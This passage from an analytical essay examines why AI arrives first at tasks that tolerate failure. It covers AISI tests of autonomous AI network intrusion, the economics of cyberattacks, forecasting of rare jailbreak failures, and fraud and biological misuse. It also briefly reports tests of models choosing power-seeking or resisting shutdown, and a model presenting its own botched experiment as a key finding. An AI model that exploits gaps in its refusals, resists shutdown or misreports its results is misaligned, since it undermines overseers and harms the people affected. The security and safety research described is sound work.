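Training data may also explain part of the order. Models can train on physics papers, proofs and public code, but few companies publish complete records of their refunds or their employees' mouse clicks. Astra's physics score fell only from 49 to 46 without web access, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to models having memorised much of the literature. By contrast, Epoch AI noted in a February article that time horizons for tasks involving clicking on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, though they were growing at about the same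 rate.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Models had much less to remember about *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026, and Astra still won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty. It scored lower in the original game, though the original's hardest setting is harder.

Commercial priorities also affect which uses arrive first. According to the same Epoch article, the US has 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs that pay around $70,000. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to improve programming first even if writing were equally tolerant of failure. Mathematical breakthroughs earn little money directly, but the public attention they bring could also make mathematics a research priority.

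Liability and regulation also delay every-time tasks. A hobbyist needs no permission to try a cipher, but a driverless taxi company needs a licence and has to pay for the injuries it causes. The delay for driverless cars therefore includes time spent gathering safety evidence, satisfying regulators and earning public trust, as well as improving the software. Some of this delay may remain even if AI makes very few mistakes.

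In practice, how reliable AI has to be depends on the human error rate. If clerks get 2% of refunds wrong, an AI with a 1% error rate is an improvement unless its errors are more expensive. Driving is hard to automate partly because human drivers injure people on so few trips. In other jobs, people make frequent mistakes, and AI may need to be only 90% or 99% reliable to do better. Regulators and customers may hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, but this is partly a choice about rules rather than a limit on the technology.

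These explanations overlap, so we can't yet tell from the record how much each contributes. Tasks that need dependability usually also involve responsibility for harm, and companies often keep data about them private. The forecast got the rough order right, but a better way to predict which uses will arrive next may be to look for tasks that developers can specify and check, then ask how many nines of reliability users need.

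### Research on AI itself

AI research doesn't fit the forecast neatly. Failed experiments usually waste little, but agents at OpenAI completed less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026. In Epoch's trials, models were worse at designing experiments and interpreting results than at writing code.

One reason is that research involves many kinds of work. Epoch AI divides the research at AI companies into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each. Searching for a faster training method may need only one success, while measuring whether the method works has to be right every time.

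GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake in Epoch's October trial. It ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A laboratory could let Astra propose a hundred experiments and run the ten best, but a researcher would still have to notice when a surprising result came from a bad setting.

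## Do harmful uses arrive before beneficial ones and before defences?

Harmful uses of AI have not generally arrived before beneficial ones, but some are arriving before the defences against them are ready. Scams, break-ins and mathematical proofs can all succeed after failed attempts, and AI became useful for all three in 2025 and 2026. AI also helped software makers fix security flaws at record rates before officials saw a matching rise in attacks. Defending a live network is harder to hand over to AI, because a mistake can shut down the services being protected.

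### Does an attacker need only one success?

The usual reason for expecting harm first is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. If so, an inconsistent model is useful to the attacker long before the defender can rely on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a version of this argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed.

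The argument works well for a criminal who doesn't care which company he breaks into. Suppose an attack works on one company in 200. If he tries it on 1,000 companies, he has a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one and will get into five on average. Each company still has a 99.5% chance of escaping, so the attack can be profitable for the criminal even though the risk to any one company is small. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets gains nothing by attacking 999 others.

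A break-in also has many steps, and an intruder usually has to get all of them right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. If every step were equally hard and the model could never repair a mistake, its success rate per step would have risen from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

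Detection can reverse the roles of attacker and defender. An intruder in a monitored network has to stay unnoticed at every step, which is an every-time task, while the defender needs to notice only once. If each of 32 steps independently has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, only 19% of intruders get through unnoticed. Real defenders will often do worse, because an intruder whose methods escape notice at one step will probably escape it at the next.

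False alarms also weaken the defender's advantage. Suppose a company's systems record a million harmless events a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The staff then have 1,000 false alarms to check every day and may overlook a real one. The mathematician had the same problem with a checker that accepted too many bad proofs.

Failure has consequences for attackers too. Murphy and Stone point out that the threat of prison deters some attacks that would otherwise be worthwhile, and that intelligence agencies often identify attackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malicious software. An AI working alone might leave fewer of these traces.

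Defenders can also survive some failures, for instance by restoring data from backups. Computer Weekly quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describing cyberspace so far as a place of "harm, contestation, but not catastrophe". One reason he gives is that people can normally use advanced code for good as well as harm. He thinks AI puts this in doubt, and he worries most about powerful tools reaching people who never had them before.

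### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some defensive tasks are also one-success tasks. Searching a program for flaws is much the same job whether the aim is to exploit them or fix them, and a defender, like an attacker, can discard false leads. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

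Software makers are doing the same on a much larger scale. By November 2026, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Defenders also have an advantage in this search, because a software maker can examine its code before anyone else sees it. Murphy and Stone cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first.

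Installing the fixes is closer to an every-time task. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasons. Attackers get a clear signal, because an attack either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, and they have to act on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off employees' remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

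Even a low failure rate adds up over many patches. If a company installs 500 patches a year and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking an important service, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 39%.

Companies can make patching more tolerant of failure by trying each patch on a copy of the system first and keeping a way to undo it, but every day of testing gives attackers another day to use the flaw. The NCSC suggests judging an automated defence by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summarising threat reports for human analysts does well on all five, so Chismon recommends starting with uses like that. He says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

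### Does more AI on both sides favour attack or defence?

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if the overall level of investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

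| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better AI therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But the figures in the table hold only if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and a company that can't install fixes gains little from finding flaws with AI. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes only nine in ten of those it finds, the attacker's chance of success is 90% rather than 18%.

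Real programs also keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Murphy and Stone note that even a fix can introduce one. They cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of the products defenders must protect, although it may also help them design safer systems.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, likewise expect AI to favour attackers in the short term. They found that defenders were already using AI to detect threats, but rarely to fix flaws. They think the balance could eventually shift toward defence, and recommend giving defenders early access to new models.

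### Companies that patch slowly

Many companies are far from the bottom of that table. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge" organisations, meaning firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

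Such companies have often escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove much of this protection by making each attack cheaper. An attack is profitable on average if the chance of success multiplied by the average gain from a success exceeds its cost.

The Decoder reports that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost AISI about $85 in computing with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If a successful attack earned $1,000, attempts with Claude would break even at a success rate of 8.5%, and attempts with DeepSeek at 0.12%.

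This exaggerates the change, because the cheaper model may succeed less often, and criminals have other costs, such as turning stolen data into money. But falling prices still make break-ins more of a one-success task. Criminals may find it worth spending a few dollars on computing to attack a small firm that would never have justified a week of a skilled criminal's time.

A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that the danger will be temporary. When automated hacking tools became widely available in the 2000s, both attackers and serious defenders used them, and the tools became standard equipment for everyone. The same may happen with AI, but Murphy and Stone are worried about companies that are not serious defenders. These companies tend to increase their security spending only after a successful attack, so they would be harmed before they adopted AI defences, even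 if good ones were already on sale.

### How reliable are AI attackers?

The argument about one success assumes that AI attackers are unreliable, but in one recent test they were not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with advice from the NCSC and gave it stronger security than The Last Ones. It also had experts review the design, and it didn't plant a way in, as it had in earlier tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs:

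| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. Both Astra models worked without human help, formed and tested their own hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

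OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, but its GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. This fits the weak claim, that reliable performance follows soon after the first successes. The real change may have been smaller, because AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

If the true success rate were 88%, the chance of 23 successes in a row would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably higher. The bigger uncertainty is that every run attacked the same network. A model that finds a way in once will often find it again, so the result is good evidence of consistency but much weaker evidence of how many other networks these models could break into.

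The conditions also made the test easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that limit their help with hacking in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

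The lack of a security team matters most for the argument about one success, because the intruder mostly didn't have to stay unnoticed, which is an every-time task. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing the test doesn't show the limit of the models' abilities.

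Few criminals can use a model like the one AISI tested, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives the more permissive version only to approved security users. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC still wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

One reason for urgency is that open-weight models may soon catch up, and their makers can't stop people from removing the safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at attack skills. The Decoder reports that they were more recently about seven months behind on The Last Ones. If that lag holds, criminals could have an open model as skilled as GPT-6 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that earlier lags don't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

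### Attacks in the real world

Real attacks with AI became common later than the test results might suggest. In February 2026, Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said that it was seeing criminals use AI to trick people, but little evidence of AI coordinating or carrying out attacks (NCC Group, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In late September and early November, officials had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in patches.

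On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

This is compatible with what officials said earlier in the month. They were waiting for attackers to exploit the many newly discovered flaws, but attackers seem to have used AI mainly to try familiar methods more often. We would expect this pattern from the argument about repeated attempts, because attempts that take little effort don't have to be clever. Similarly, when models from four AI companies got into real systems during security tests over the summer, most of them used basic methods.

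It's hard to tell which attacks involved AI, because investigators usually see what an attacker did rather than which tools he used. Anley expected attackers using AI to look faster and more competent, but a skilled team with ordinary automated tools can look the same. Investigators may also find more AI attacks simply because they have started looking for them.

Breach reports also leave out failed attempts. Without those, we can't tell whether a larger share of attacks is succeeding or attackers are just trying more often.

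### Rare failures among millions of requests

AI companies face a version of the defender's problem. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with bad intentions may need a refusal to fail only once. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of producing no harmful answers. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over three million it is 95%.

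*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict these failures from small tests. The method measures how likely each request is to produce the harmful output, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability, while an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A model can refuse a request in every trial and still have a small chance of answering it the next time.

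The riskiest request in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small set, because a large set contains more unusual requests. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If the highest probability is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10^−6) among 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10^−4) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues:

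| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

The actual method fits the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the small test and then extends it. It is based on extreme value theory, which people also use to estimate the size of rare floods.

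Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by having a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used small samples of requests to predict the highest probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were.

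A simpler method that fitted a curve to all of the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that fitted only the riskiest few. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also tested whether a model would make harmful choices of its own, such as seeking power or resisting being shut down. They asked it multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of five percentage points. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

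The total risk can be high even if no single request is very likely to work. If a few requests account for most of the risk, a company may be able to find and block them. But when the risk is spread over many requests, blocking the worst ones achieves little, and the company has to make the model's refusals more reliable in general.

Jones and colleagues tested requests written in advance, whereas a determined person learns from each refusal and changes his approach, so their forecasts may be too low for real misuse. On the other hand, their experiment included no monitoring. A company that monitors its users can close an account after a few suspicious attempts, so a person who needs thousands of tries has to escape notice thousands of times. The largest deployments they simulated also had far fewer requests than the billions that AI models answer each day.

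### Fraud, break-ins and biological misuse

How much an unreliable model helps a criminal depends on how many attempts he can make and whether he can tell when one has worked:

| | Fraud | Breaking into networks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable attempts | Very many | Many, but fewer against a watched target | Few |
| Cost of a failure | Almost nothing | Small, unless someone detects it | High |
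| Recognising success | Easy, because money arrives | Usually easy | Hard |

Fraud fits the one-success pattern best. If a scam message fools one person in 10,000, a million messages will fool 100. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale, through false messages, faked voices and similar tricks, while most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. They cite studies in which attacks that manipulate people rose by 135% and voice scams by 260% after ChatGPT came into use, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increases.

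Even fraudsters can't make unlimited attempts, because email providers and banks can more easily spot large numbers of similar messages. AI could weaken this defence by making each message different.

Biological misuse has almost the opposite features. Murphy and Stone point out that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Each attempt takes scarce resources and risks discovery, which limits how much an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, three attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success, whereas 100 would give more than 99%. It may also be hard to tell whether an attempt has worked, which makes further attempts less useful.

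An unreliable model should therefore help fraudsters much earlier than it helps anyone seeking a biological weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because a single biological attack could do far more harm than a very large number of scams, so even a small probability matters. The protection also weakens as models become more reliable. Fraudsters already profit from models that usually fail, and extra reliability adds fairly little to what they can do. Going from 5% to 95% success would make an enormous difference to someone who can make only a few attempts. The reliability a shop would need before trusting AI with its refunds could also make the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse more likely.
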